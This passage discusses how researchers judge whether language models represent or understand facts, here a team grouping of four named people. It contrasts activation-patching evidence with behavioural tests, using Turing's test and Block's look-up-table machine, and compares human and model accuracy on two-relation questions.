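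Before calling an activation a misrepresentation of Bob's team, the researcher needs evidence, like that from donor 3, that the activation follows the team rather than the clause order when the two differ. An activation that encodes "second clause" is correct about the clause even when Bob's real teammate is in the first clause, so it doesn't misrepresent his team.

The other disagreement is over whether to judge use relative to a particular task, as Harding does. On that view, the same activations might represent Bob's team for the question about his teammate but not for the question about the warning. *Representation in large language models* objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less explanatory. If one stored fact explains both answers, it seems odd to count it as two representations, but it takes an experiment to show whether one fact does explain both.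 Reporting the effect of the same patch on several tasks is useful on either view.

Matsutani and colleagues use a definition with two of the three parts. They say a model has a world model if an observer can recover a relevant property of the world from the model's activations and those activations causally contribute to its predictions. Berg and colleagues' experiments address only whether such a property can be recovered.

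### Does the right behaviour suffice?

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of how well they converse. Someone who applies the same approach to understanding would say that a model understands the teams if it answers every sensible question about them, and would have no reason to look at its activations.

The standard objection to behavioural tests comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up a stored reply to everything that could have been said so far. Block thought the machine obviously had no intelligence, even though it would behave intelligently. Nobody could build such a table for conversation in general, but four names can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so a model could answer a short list of questions about them with a few fixed patterns. A behavioural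 test of groupings therefore needs unfamiliar relations, longer chains and consequences that the text doesn't state.

Anyone who holds this view also has to specify which behaviour counts. Evelo and colleagues gave 32 people the two-relation questions. The people scored 77% overall, against 93% for the models. They were better at naming the person (83%) than at writing the formula (71%), while the models were better at writing the formula. Judged by formulas, then, the models understand the relations better than the people do, but the comparison is much closer for finding the right person and could change again with harder questions.

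Lepori and colleagues note that work on world models tends to exclude look-up tables and to expect a representation that supports other operations. By this standard, the patching test is hard to interpret if the model answers every question about the teams correctly, including whom Bob would warn, but no patch at any of the four names in the description has an effect. The model would then be working out the grouping from the text each time a question required it. This is understanding on the behavioural view, but on the internal view, which requires a representation of the grouping, it depends on whether the model assembles a usable one at the question. The researcher would have to repeat the patches there before concluding that the model has none.
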